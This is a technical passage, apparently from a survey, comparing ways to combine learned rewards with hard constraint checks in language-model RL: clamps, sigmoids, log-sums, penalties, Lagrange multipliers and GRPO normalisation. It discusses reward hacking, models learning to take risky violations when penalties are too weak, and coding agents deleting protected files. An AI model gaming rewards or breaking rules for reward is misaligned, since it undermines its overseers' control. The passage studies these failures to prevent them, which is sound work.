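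*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that the sign of the reward can bias adversarial imitation learning toward longer or shorter episodes. In this method, a discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from an expert's demonstration, and a formula turns D into a reward. The bias arises because the usual algorithms give a reward of 0 for everything after an episode ends.

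| Reward | Possible signs | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | zero or positive | the agent prolongs episodes |
| log D | zero or negative | the agent ends episodes early |
| log D − log(1 − D) | either | the agent may end episodes early at the start of training |

The last formula is the logit. As long as the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert, the logit is mostly negative for the agent, as it would be in VARL. The agent can then improve its total reward more easily by ending the episode than by imitating the expert.

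Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the opposite problem, called survival bias, with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The optimal discriminator between these two paths gives D = 0.5 for the move from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the move to the goal and D = 0 for the move back. If the reward is −log(1 − D), with natural logarithms, these moves earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent earns 1.78 on the expert's path and 2.44 on the detour, because going back lets it collect the reward for the first move again.

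An experiment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, shows how strong this bias can be. The reward was −log(1 − D), with an untrained discriminator that gave D = 0.5 for every action, so the robot earned the same positive reward at each step whatever it did. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than a policy that directly copied the demonstrations. The reward contained no information about good movement, so the robot can only have learned from episodes ending when it fell.

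One solution is to let the discriminator learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of fixing it at 0. The return then includes the reward the agent would get by staying in that state forever. Endings typical of the expert can therefore get a higher reward than endings the expert avoids.

The team tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks as quickly as possible. With −log(1 − D) and a fixed reward of 0 after the episode ended, the arm failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. It learned quickly with the team's method, but the published algorithm uses the logit instead of −log(1 − D), so the comparison may reflect both the change of formula and the learned reward for ending an episode.

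To apply this solution to constraints, the designers would also have to mark episodes that end in a violation differently from those that end in success. Otherwise, the discriminator receives the same end state after every episode, so it cannot give a violation a lower end-state reward than a success.

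## Repairs that keep the product

Sign reversal happens only when the learned reward r is negative, so most repairs change r before multiplying it by the check. The table shows five of these repairs applied to the landlord letters. Letters A and B are good, C and D are poor, and B and D disclose the address.

| Method | Formula | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product | r × c | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
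| Clamp at zero | max(r, 0) × c | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift by 3 | (r + 3) × c − 3 | 2 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| Sigmoid | σ(r) × c | 0.88 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Sum of logarithms | log σ(r) + log max(c, 0.01) | −0.13 | −4.68 | −1.31 | −5.92 |
| Sigmoid with a floor on the check | σ(r) × (1 − 0.4 × (1 − c)) | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The plain product ranks D above C. None of the five repairs does, but the clamp gives C the same score as both violations, and the floor ranks B above C.

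### Clamping at zero

BoTorch, a Meta software library for Bayesian optimisation, contains both the clamp and the shift. Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model of past experiments to choose the next one. Here r is the objective, the quantity to maximise, and c is a number between 0 and 1 for how well a candidate meets the constraints. One function, which the documentation describes as suitable for non-negative objectives, replaces any negative objective value with 0 and then multiplies by c.

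Clamping removes sign reversal but creates silenced violations. Under GRPO, letter A gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. Training therefore discourages C for being a poor letter, and it discourages D by the same amount even though D violates the constraint.

How often this happens depends on the reward model's zero point, which preference data don't determine. If the reward model had scored every letter 3 points lower, all four clamped products would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group. The clamp is also most likely to remove the check's effect on prompts that ask for something forbidden, where responses that pass the check tend to score poorly. Robotics teams who rewrite penalties as positive rewards avoid negative totals without setting them all to the same value.

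### Shifting by a constant

A second BoTorch function handles objectives that can be negative. It adds a constant M, which the library calls the "infeasible cost", then clamps and multiplies as before, and finally subtracts M. As long as r + M is never negative, the clamp does nothing and the result is

(r + M) × c − M = r × c − M × (1 − c)

The right side is the plain product minus a penalty for violating the rule. The shift works because the size of this penalty doesn't depend on r.

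When c is either 0 or 1, subtracting M at the end leaves each compliant response with its learned reward and gives every complete violation a score of −M. The subtraction has no effect on GRPO, which removes any constant shared by all rewards in the group.

The repair fails if M is smaller than the magnitude of the most negative reward. With M = 0.5, letter C has r + M = −0.5. Without a clamp, C would score −1 and D −0.5, which is sign reversal again. With BoTorch's clamp, they tie at −0.5. For a compliant response, the function returns the higher of r and −M, which amounts to clamping the reward at −M instead of at 0.

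A very large M also causes a problem, because the model learns much less about writing a good letter. Raising M from 3 to 30 leaves A and C at 2 and −1 but lowers both violations to −30. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then shrinks the gap between the advantages of A and C from 1.47 to 0.20. Choosing M is therefore much like choosing the weight of an additive penalty.

A larger M does help with partial violations. If B named only the street and had c = 0.5, it would score −0.25 with M = 3, above the fully compliant C. With M = 10 it would score −3.75, well below C.

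Reward models usually have no fixed minimum, so designers have to estimate M. Min-max scaling estimates it from the data, by subtracting the lowest reward seen so far and dividing by the range. If the four letters were the only data, C and D would both have the minimum reward and score 0, so the check could not separate them. More data makes such ties rarer, but a response that sets a new low always scores 0.

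BoTorch also has to turn a constraint into a smooth c, because its optimiser uses how the score responds to small changes in a candidate. The factor is σ(−v / η), where v is the amount by which the candidate exceeds a limit and is negative when the candidate is within it. With the shifted function's default of η = 0.001, a candidate exactly at the limit gets 0.5, one over by 0.001 gets 0.27, and one over by 0.01 gets about 0.00005. The factor is nearly all-or-nothing, but a candidate exactly at the limit, which is allowed, still loses half of r + M.

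### Applying a sigmoid

The sigmoid σ needs no estimate of the lowest reward. It is always above 0, so any response that fully complies outranks any that completely violates the constraints, even if the violating response is much better otherwise.

Its weakness is that a poor response loses little reward for a violation. How much it loses depends on the reference response, whose reward designers subtract first, as in σ(r − reference). The table shows how three possible references affect the letters' GRPO advantages.

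| Reward of the reference | A | B | C | D | Gap between C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (a very poor letter) | 1.12 | −1.00 | 0.88 | −1.00 | 1.87 |
| 0 | 1.65 | −0.80 | −0.05 | −0.80 | 0.75 |
| 3 (an excellent letter) | 1.73 | −0.63 | −0.47 | −0.63 | 0.16 |

A poor reference makes the check count heavily, but it leaves A and C close together because both easily beat the reference. An excellent reference separates A from C, but the check then hardly matters for C and D. Designers who use the product therefore still choose how much the rule counts, by picking a reference instead of a weight.

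Leaving out the reference response is worse, because the zero point can then differ from prompt to prompt. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* tests transformations of a single learned reward, without a hard-constraint check. In its experiments, an uncentred sigmoid did substantially worse than one centred on a single reference response, and using ten references instead of one made little difference.

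### Meta's calibrated reward

*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta, 2024) describes Constrained Generative Policy Optimization, a method that multiplies a centred sigmoid by a set of hard checks. It subtracts the reward of a baseline response to the same prompt before applying σ, as Li and colleagues did in their work on length. The result, called the calibrated reward, lies strictly between 0 and 1. Programs and language models check responses for correctness, factual accuracy, safety, needless refusals and adherence to exact instructions, with a different set of checks for each type of task. A response that fails any applicable check gets a reward of 0. Because the calibrated reward is always positive, the product cannot reverse sign.

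The baseline is either a response from the model before reinforcement learning or a "golden" response from existing training data. Based on the table above, a golden baseline should weaken the checks, because it puts most responses in the low part of the sigmoid.

If every response to a prompt breaks a rule, GRPO gives them all an advantage of 0, so training doesn't discourage the violations. As the paper writes it, this implementation's update instead subtracts the average reward of a whole batch of prompts and does not divide by a standard deviation. The violations then get a negative weight as long as responses to other prompts in the batch earned some reward. With a batch average of 0.4, a violation gets −0.4 and a compliant response with a calibrated reward of 0.05 gets −0.35. Training discourages both, so breaking a rule still adds little to the penalty for a poor response.

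The method also multiplies by a factor that falls as the model drifts from its starting point:

max(1 − log(new probability / original probability) / limit, 0)

Once a response reaches the drift limit, this factor is 0, so a compliant response can score the same as a violating one. This brings back the tie that the sigmoid had removed.

Xu and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, the probability of a violation shrinks towards zero as training continues. One assumption is that the policy with the highest average product always complies. This is reasonable if the model can freely choose a compliant response to every prompt, but the proof doesn't cover cases where a model can raise its average product by taking risks that sometimes lead to violations.

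The experiments trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on five kinds of task. The baseline, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), used one merged reward model and no judges.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | PPO without judges | Calibrated reward × judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH problems solved | 44% | 46% | 48% |
| HumanEval coding problems solved, no examples given | 15% | 0.6% | 76% |
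| Instructions followed (IFEval) | 75% | 81% | 83% |
| Unsafe responses to adversarial prompts | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 16% | 12% | 4% |

In one ablation, the team trained on the learned reward without any judges but kept the rest of its method, including the sigmoid. Coding performance without examples fell sharply after about 180 of the 600 training steps, much as it had with PPO, and the gains in mathematics were smaller. The judges had evidently prevented this collapse in the full method.

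Safety is the closest of these measures to the ban on addresses, and the product reward led to unsafe responses 5% of the time, the highest rate of any method in the comparison. Two variants that used the same judges without this product reward had rates of 2% and 1%, though the one with the 1% rate refused 24% of harmless requests. The product may not be the cause, since one judge sets the reward to 0 for needless refusals, which pushes the model towards answering. The ablation without judges covered only mathematics and code, so it doesn't show whether the product made responses less safe.

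A second ablation varied the amount of preliminary preference training. Starting after 3,000 steps gave better final results than starting with none on every benchmark but one. Starting after 14,000 steps gave higher initial results but no better final ones. Neither ablation replaced the calibrated reward with the raw one, so the experiments do not measure how much the sigmoid contributed.

*Faithful GRPO* (2026) directly compares a product with a sum. It trains a model that reasons about images, with extra rewards for reasoning that is consistent with the final answer and grounded in the image.

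| Training | Accuracy | Inconsistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Extra rewards multiplied in | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Extra rewards added | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Constraints normalised separately | 67.2% | 1.7% |

The added version is partly gated, because a consistent response earns its extra third of the reward only if the answer is correct. Even so, giving consistency its own share of the reward reduced violations far more than multiplying everything together, and accuracy was also slightly higher.

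### Adding logarithms

Taking the logarithm of a product turns it into a sum, in which no factor scales another. Wang and colleagues combine several learned rewards this way:

u = log σ(r₁ − reference₁) + log σ(r₂ − reference₂) + …

They call a response "good" on a property if a judge would prefer it to the reference, so each σ is the probability that the response is good on one property. If the judgements are independent for a given response, the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on every property, and in this sense the sum acts as a logical AND.

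Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, and another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their raw rewards add up to the same total. But the first response has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both properties, while the second has about a 45% chance, so the transformed sum favours the first, more balanced response.

The logarithm also suits training with a KL penalty. In theory, such training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(u / β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If u is the logarithm of a probability p, this factor becomes p^(1/β), so the model never produces a response that has no chance of being good. An ordinary product lowers the probability of poor responses much less. With β = 0.1 and the reward σ(r) × c, training lowers the odds of B relative to A by a factor of about 6,700,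 but the odds of D relative to C by only about 15.

A hard check is the extreme case, since log 0 is minus infinity and no algorithm can train on an infinite reward. Designers would need a floor for c, such as 0.01. A violation then lowers the reward by log 1 − log 0.01 ≈ 4.6 points whatever the learned reward, so the repair has become an additive penalty, and the floor sets its size. This is why the logarithmic row in the first table ranks C above B and still ranks B above D. A learned reward far below its reference can lower the total by more than 4.6 points, because log σ has no lower limit.

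Wang and colleagues tested the transformed sum on two learned rewards, helpfulness and harmlessness, with no hard check. They compared it with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards. At every distance from the starting model, the transformed sum produced more responses that beat the starting model's median on both properties. It also did better when they picked the best of several samples and when the model had moved very little. The AND effect probably explains the advantage in those cases, because the model had little chance to exploit errors in the rewards. In tests on helpfulness, applying the log-sigmoid without a reference hurt performance, and subtracting a reference without the log-sigmoid changed nothing.

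Later results are less favourable. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* used PPO to train a 2-billion-parameter model on one learned reward, then compared its responses with those from before reinforcement learning. The win rates below are corrected for length, and 50% means no improvement.

| Transformation of the learned reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid, centred | 47.6% |
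| Min-max scaling | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid, centred | 70.8% |

With the log-sigmoid, the learned reward kept rising while response quality fell. The study recommends bounded rewards, but the log-sigmoid is bounded only from above. The study tested a single reward, so this is evidence about reward hacking, not about the logical AND. The plain sigmoid also helped less under GRPO, where it raised one model's final win rate from about 52% to 62% but lowered another's from about 84% to 81%. The team suspects that much of the benefit comes from stabilising PPO's second network, which GRPO doesn't have.

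Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, keep the flattening at high rewards and add a threshold. Their harmlessness reward grows logarithmically above the threshold and, below it, falls twice as steeply as the raw reward. They add this to an unchanged helpfulness reward. Excluding ties, a judge model preferred the resulting model to one trained on a plain sum in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons. Without the steeper slope, helpfulness dropped severely because the model often avoided answering.

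The best transformation also depends on how a system uses its samples. *InfAlign* (2024) reports that the logarithm is optimal for the ordinary win rate, but not when only the best or the worst of four responses counts. The worst of four is the more relevant measure if a single violation is enough to cause harm.

A smooth minimum is another way to approximate a logical AND. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to improve molecules, uses −(1/k) × log Σ exp(−k × xᵢ), where the xᵢ are the scores and a larger k brings the result closer to the lowest score. Unlike a geometric mean, it accepts negative numbers. It does not multiply, so it cannot reverse sign, but a violation may leave the result unchanged. For example, the minimum of r and c is −1 for both C and D, because the poor writing already determines the score.

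### Factors kept above zero

In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu and colleagues set the reward for a wrong answer to 0 but use gentler factors to judge the reasoning behind a correct one. A language model labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, an unnecessary reversal, or wrong. The reward is

share of useful steps × Π (1 − λₖ × share of steps of kind k) × conciseness factor

where Π multiplies one factor for each kind of undesirable step. The weights λ are 0.05 for mechanical steps, 0.20 for redundant ones, 0.25 for reversals and 0.40 for errors, so none of these factors can fall below 0.6. If two of ten steps are wrong and the rest useful, the response keeps 0.8 × 0.92 ≈ 74% of what ten useful steps of the same length would earn. If the two steps are merely mechanical, it keeps 79%.

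The team chose this form because brevity could make up for poor reasoning in a sum, and one category could reduce the reward to zero in an unrestricted product. Removing the penalty factors lowered average accuracy from 66.4% to 60.9% and the share of useful steps from 64.5% to 61.0%. The ablations did not include factors that can reach zero, so they support having penalties but don't show whether this particular floor helps.

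A floor suits preferences because a correct solution with a redundant step is still worth learning from. For a hard constraint, a floor lets a high enough learned reward outweigh a violation. With a floor of 0.6, breaking the rule increases the final reward whenever it raises the learned reward by more than two-thirds. Letter B keeps 0.55 of its 0.92 points, twice the score of C, and has a positive advantage of 0.32, so training makes disclosing the address more likely. Trust-Anchored Gating has the same kind of floor on its brevity factor. A floor also doesn't prevent sign reversal, since multiplying −1 by 0.6 raises it to −0.6.

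Instruction-following training can have the same problem with graded checks. *ScopeIF* (2026) scores each part of a text that a constraint covers as exp(−α × violation), which is always above 0, and takes the geometric mean over the parts. The result depends only on the average violation, so one serious lapse among ten parts scores the same as ten lapses a tenth as large. Averaging these scores over constraints could let partial credit outweigh full compliance. *ScopeIF* therefore combines them with a separate 0-or-1 signal for each constraint, so that satisfying one more constraint always raises the reward by more than partial credit can.

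## Penalties added to the reward

An additive penalty subtracts a set amount for a violation, however good or bad the response is otherwise:

r − M(1 − c)

M is the penalty for a complete violation when designers fix it in advance, and λ is a penalty that training adjusts. The table shows the landlord letters under two values of M.

| Letter | r | c | Score, M = 2 | Score, M = 4 | Advantage, M = 2 | Advantage, M = 4 |
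|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| B | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.47 | −0.05 |
| C | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.34 | 0.15 |
| D | −1 | 0 | −3 | −5 | −1.42 | −1.46 |

D scores exactly M less than C, and would still do so if both letters had a learned reward of 0 or −10. The penalty therefore prevents both sign reversal and silenced violations. With M = 2, though, letter B still scores higher than C despite disclosing the address, and because B's advantage is positive, training makes it more likely. With M = 4, both compliant letters score higher than both letters that violate the constraint.

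### How large the penalty has to be

For every compliant response to beat every complete violation, the worst compliant response must beat the most attractive violation. If their learned rewards are r_min and r_max, this requires r_min > r_max − M, or

M > r_max − r_min

So M must exceed the range of r, which is 3.5 for the letters.

GRPO needs slightly more than the right ranking, because a penalty of M lowers a violation's reward relative to the group mean by only M times the share of responses that comply. Half the letters comply and B's learned reward is 1.875 above the mean, so training discourages B only if M is above 3.75. If only one response in eight complied, M would have to be above 15 to discourage a violation whose learned reward was as far above the mean as B's.

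Partial violations also require a larger M. A letter with c = 0.9 is penalized by only a tenth of M, so M would have to exceed 35 to guarantee that the letter scores below every compliant one. Designers can instead subtract all of M whenever c is below 1, but then a compliant response that the check mistakenly scores slightly below 1 gets the same penalty as a real violation.

Unlike the product, the sum doesn't depend on the reward model's zero point, but it still depends on the scale, because stretching the scale widens the range of r while M stays the same.

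Most reward models have no upper or lower limit, so designers can only estimate the range from responses they have seen, and training then produces new responses that may fall outside it. If the model learns to write a letter that discloses the address and earns r = 6, that letter ties with A at M = 4. Retraining the reward model can also change its scale. When judges always rank a pair the same way, the preference loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards widens. If a new reward model spread the letters' rewards 1.5 times as widely, B would score −0.25 at M = 4 and C −1.5, so the penalty would no longer be large enough to keep B below C.

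Choosing an enormous M is not a good solution because, as with the shifted product, the model then learns little about writing good letters.

Penalties work better with a bounded reward. The sigmoid keeps r between 0 and 1, so M = 1 is always enough for complete violations. The letters then score 0.88, −0.08, 0.27 and −0.73, with advantages of 1.36, −0.28, 0.31 and −1.40. Unlike the product of the sigmoid and the check, this sum separates C and D by a full point.

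### Fitting the weights to ranked examples

Designers can also choose the penalties by fitting them to examples. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI did this, before its later work on multiplying helpfulness and safety scores. They start with a reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness and add a weighted sum of rule scores:

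total reward = learned reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Most of the scores φ come from simple yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A grader language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. Other scores are estimates of whether the response as a whole is ideal, less good or unacceptable. The team used 18 to 23 scores, depending on whether the model should comply, refuse briefly or refuse with empathy.

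To fit the weights w, the team generated several responses to each prompt, with the correct ranking known in advance. For a request the model should refuse, these might be one perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and one response with the forbidden content. The weights are then fitted so that the total reward ranks the responses correctly. In effect, this uses data to find an M large enough to outweigh any extra learned reward that the forbidden answer receives.

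The method scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, against 91.7 for training on human safety feedback and 95.8 for training on helpfulness alone. It needed only 518 hand-labelled responses, which the team used to tune the grader's instructions. The grader's average accuracy on the statements rose from 44% with the smallest model to 94% with the largest.

The fitted weights are only as reliable as the examples used to fit them. If the model learns during training to produce violations that earn a much higher learned reward than any in those examples, the weights may again be too small. Refitting them for a new reward model takes little effort, because a model generates the examples.

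### Violations that happen by chance

So far, the check has known for certain whether a given response breaks the rule. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposal for controlling AI agents while they run, considers an action that only sometimes leads to a violation. An agent can choose a safe action worth 0 or a risky one. The risky action earns G with probability 1 − ε and causes a violation with probability ε, which costs M. Its average reward is

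(1 − ε)G − εM

This is above 0 whenever ε < G / (G + M), so for any finite penalty, the risky action is worthwhile if the probability of violation is small enough. With G = 1 and M = 99, the agent gains by taking the risk whenever that probability is below 1%.

The argument depends on fixing M first and then choosing ε. If designers know G and ε, they can always find a sufficient penalty:

M > G(1 − ε) / ε

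When G = 1 and ε = 0.001, any M above 999 is enough. Besanson acknowledges that the example shows only that a finite penalty cannot work in general and doesn't rule out every reward function.

It also doesn't apply directly to the landlord letters, because a letter either contains the address or doesn't. An M larger than the range of r is enough to rank every letter with the address above every letter without it. An agent's designers can sometimes get the same certainty by checking the action instead of its outcome. If c is 0 whenever the agent takes the risky action, M only has to exceed G, but the check must be able to detect the risk beforehand.

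The product does worse than the penalty in the same example. It gives a violation a reward of 0 instead of −M, so the risky action has a higher expected reward than the safe one for every ε below 1. If the safe action were worth 0.9 and G were 1, the risky action would have the higher expected reward at violation rates below 10% under the product, but only below 2% under a penalty of 4.

Besanson recommends a constrained formulation instead, with a limit of zero on violations. This limit rules out the risky action, but training methods usually need a small positive limit. A limit of 1% would allow an action that causes a violation once in a thousand attempts.

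With GRPO, a penalty that is large enough in theory can still fail. Suppose four of eight attempts take the risky action, with G = 1 and ε = 0.001. No violation occurs in 99.6% of such groups, so each risky attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each safe one gets −1. When a violation does occur and M is very large, the violating attempt gets about −2.65 and the other three risky attempts get about +0.38 each. Raising M further barely changes these numbers because the standard deviation grows in proportion. On average, training therefore favours the risky action however large the penalty is. Not dividing by the standard deviation removes this limit on the penalty's effect, but then a rare penalty of 1,000 points causes a huge update.

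### Letting training set the price

A Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty weight that training adjusts until the average cost falls to a limit d. With 1 − c as the cost, the objective is

E[r] − λ × (E[1 − c] − d)

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the same formula for a learned cost. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a batch of responses, and each gets an r and a c.
2. An ordinary reinforcement learning update trains the model on r − λ(1 − c), with λ held fixed. The constant λd doesn't affect this update.
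3. The algorithm calculates the average of 1 − c, which is the share of violations if c is always 0 or 1.
4. It changes λ to max(0, λ + η × (average of 1 − c − d)), where η sets the size of the step.

Suppose d is 0.01, η is 1, and half the responses disclose the address. The multiplier λ rises by 0.49 per round and would pass 3.5 in the eighth round if the model's behaviour didn't change. With a limit this low, the penalty can rise much faster than it can fall, because once violations drop below 1%, λ falls by at most 0.01 per round.

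The multiplier removes the need to guess M, but it enforces the constraint only on average. The same λ applies to every prompt, so a violation still increases the penalized reward wherever it raises r by more than λ. The violations the limit allows will tend to occur on the prompts where breaking the rule raises r most.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this method to language models. Crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The team then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels set the cost model's zero point, so harmful responses should have a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

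The team wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0. They considered this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Because safe responses have negative costs, they can offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses at −1 and one at +8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of 0. If every cost were either 0 or 1, safe responses could not offset harmful ones in this way.

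After three rounds of training on the model Alpaca-7B, human evaluators found its responses both more helpful and less harmful. The team also reports a better balance between helpfulness and harmlessness than with a fixed weight. According to Girgis and colleagues, Moskovitz and colleagues used multipliers in the same year to limit the individual components of a combined reward. They wanted to stop the model from over-optimising any one component, which makes the score rise while real quality falls.

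Researchers have since tried to strengthen the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and replaces the constraint on average cost with one that must hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

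### How normalisation distorts the multipliers

A multiplier works well only if raising it reliably strengthens the penalty. Girgis and colleagues found that GRPO interferes with this when it normalises a reward that already contains the penalty. The table shows the effect on the landlord letters.

| λ | Standard deviation of r − λ(1 − c) | Effect of one point of r on the advantage | Effect of a violation on the advantage |
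|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.85 | 0.54 | −1.08 |
| 4 | 2.48 | 0.40 | −1.61 |
| 40 | 19.94 | 0.05 | −2.01 |

Doubling λ from 2 to 4 strengthens the penalty by only 49% and weakens the learned reward by 26%. Within one group, one violation still offsets λ units of r, so the ranking is correct. But the penalty's strength depends on the spread of the group's rewards. With several constraints, raising the multiplier on one weakens the penalties for all the others.

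Girgis and colleagues instead normalise the reward and each cost separately and then combine them:

advantage = λ_R × normalised reward − λ₁ × normalised cost 1 − λ₂ × normalised cost 2 − …

The weights, including λ_R for the reward, add up to 1, which keeps updates from growing with the multipliers. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies Safe RLHF to models that also take images as input, limits updates similarly by dividing the training loss by 1 + λ.

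In the grid experiment, where an agent had to avoid lava and a low battery, separate normalisation made training steadier but let violations rise towards the permitted 1%. Normalising the mixture kept violations near zero, even though the multipliers were small. A rate that low would suit a hard constraint, but here it was a side effect of noisy weights that nobody had chosen.

The team compared fixed penalties, multipliers and a product in driving experiments. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path on NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark whose overall score is itself a product. The score is 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or ignores a traffic light. Otherwise, it is a weighted average of qualities such as progress and comfort. The last two columns are for real scenes.

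| Training | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes | Stayed in drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| Product | 0.612 | 0.381 | 80.0% | 0.944 |
| Tuned fixed weights, mixture normalised | 0.463 | 0.350 | 64.3% | 0.967 |
| Tuned fixed weights, normalised separately | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% | 0.890 |
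| Multipliers, mixture normalised | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% | 0.868 |
| Multipliers, normalised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% | 0.796 |

Training on the product gave a lower product score than either training with multipliers or using no reinforcement learning. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the loss of signal whenever any check fails. Training with multipliers still fell short of the 99% compliance target. The best version stayed in the drivable area in 92.8% of the real scenes, which came from the benchmark's hardest split.

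Compliance can fall during training even when the penalty meets the bound on M, as happened with the tuned fixed weights. These gave 0.8 points for staying in the drivable area and at most 0.2 for everything else, so a path that left the area could never outscore one in the same group that stayed in it. Compliance still fell from 78.9% to 64.3%, probably because in many groups every path stays in the area or every path leaves it. In those groups, as in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, normalisation can largely cancel the low weight on progress. Training then pushes towards faster driving, which can cause violations in other scenes. Separate normalisation preserves the low weight, and with it compliance fell only to 76.5%.

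The team also tested the method on school mathematics problems, with correctness and valid formatting as constraints and brevity as the reward. With a 7-billion-parameter model, normalising separately gave 88.7% correct answers, against 73.1% for the normalised mixture. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, by contrast, the multiplier enforced brevity, and the model ended up giving short guesses.

Separate normalisation has a weakness of its own when signals rise and fall together, because the sum counts their shared variation more than once. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, tried to correct this by removing the correlation before adding. For two rewards with weights a > b > 0, they show that the correction gives the lighter one a negative weight whenever the correlation exceeds

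2ab / (a² + b²)

With weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is a correlation of 0.55. In a mathematics experiment with those weights, correctness and formatting were correlated at about 0.98. The correction changed the correctness weight to 2.94 and the formatting weight to −2.01, and the formatting reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. A sum can therefore also reward violations if the check has the lower weight and the designers apply this correction.

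### Penalties for invalid outputs

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained two language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. They tested two rewards that differed only in the score for an invalid output, which was either 0, as under the product rule, or a penalty of −1. A valid diagram earned the average of three quality scores, each between 0 and 1. The table shows the results for models that had first learned from example diagrams.

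| Model | Score for invalid output | Valid outputs (of 105) | Follows diagram rules | Easy to read | Matches the reference diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1 | 102 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 99 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.594 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −1 | 101 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0 | 104 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 |

The penalty hardly changed how often either model produced valid diagrams. It made no significant difference to the quality of Llama's diagrams, but without the penalty, Qwen converged on one simple template and used it for nearly every description.

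Rombach and colleagues report that only 36 of Llama's 105 outputs were valid before reinforcement learning, compared with 78 for Qwen. These figures contradict their suggestion that the penalty was redundant for Llama because the model already produced few invalid outputs.

Normalisation better explains the similar validity rates. The team's algorithm, like GRPO, standardises rewards within a group, and each group had four outputs. Suppose three are valid and score 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82. The invalid output gets an advantage of −1.73 whether it scores 0 or −1. The penalty only shrinks the gap in advantage between the best and worst valid outputs, from 0.12 to 0.05. If all four are invalid, both versions give advantages of zero. A penalty therefore improves little on multiplication when valid outputs have learned rewards well above 0.

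The penalty's effect on Qwen is harder to explain. Rombach and colleagues think it keeps the diagrams varied because different descriptions need different valid structures. The larger quality gaps without the penalty might also have sped up the move to a high-scoring template. No experiment distinguishes between these explanations, and each setting was trained only once. Chance can affect the results a lot. When Llama started without the example diagrams, two mathematically identical versions of the −1 reward gave 39 and 88 valid outputs. Qwen's lower score for following diagram rules is more convincing because it appeared both with and without the preliminary training.

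### Penalties on failed attempts

Penalties should help most where the product gives no signal at all. Among the eight failed coding attempts, for example, any positive M separates the three that delete protected files from the other five. Li and Shi express the general point with the variance of a group's rewards. If O is the reward for completing the task and Φ is a score for the actions along the way, with weight β, then

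Var(O + βΦ) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When every attempt fails, O is constant and only β²Var(Φ) remains. The model can still learn from the group as long as some attempts break the rule and others don't.

The method uses a program to check each action and applies the penalty only to the words that produced it. It normalises the penalty and the task reward separately. On TerminalBench, this cut harmful actions by more than 80%. The agent also stayed active, taking about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with about 4 for the agent trained on task success alone.

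They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to repair software, but the task was so hard that the model solved almost nothing. When they rewarded only success, the model continued to take about 1.5 productive actions per episode. With the extra signals, this rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, although the model still did not fix the bugs. Part of the rise is unsurprising because the method rewarded some of those actions directly, but the actions it penalised also became rarer.

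### When penalties make a model too cautious

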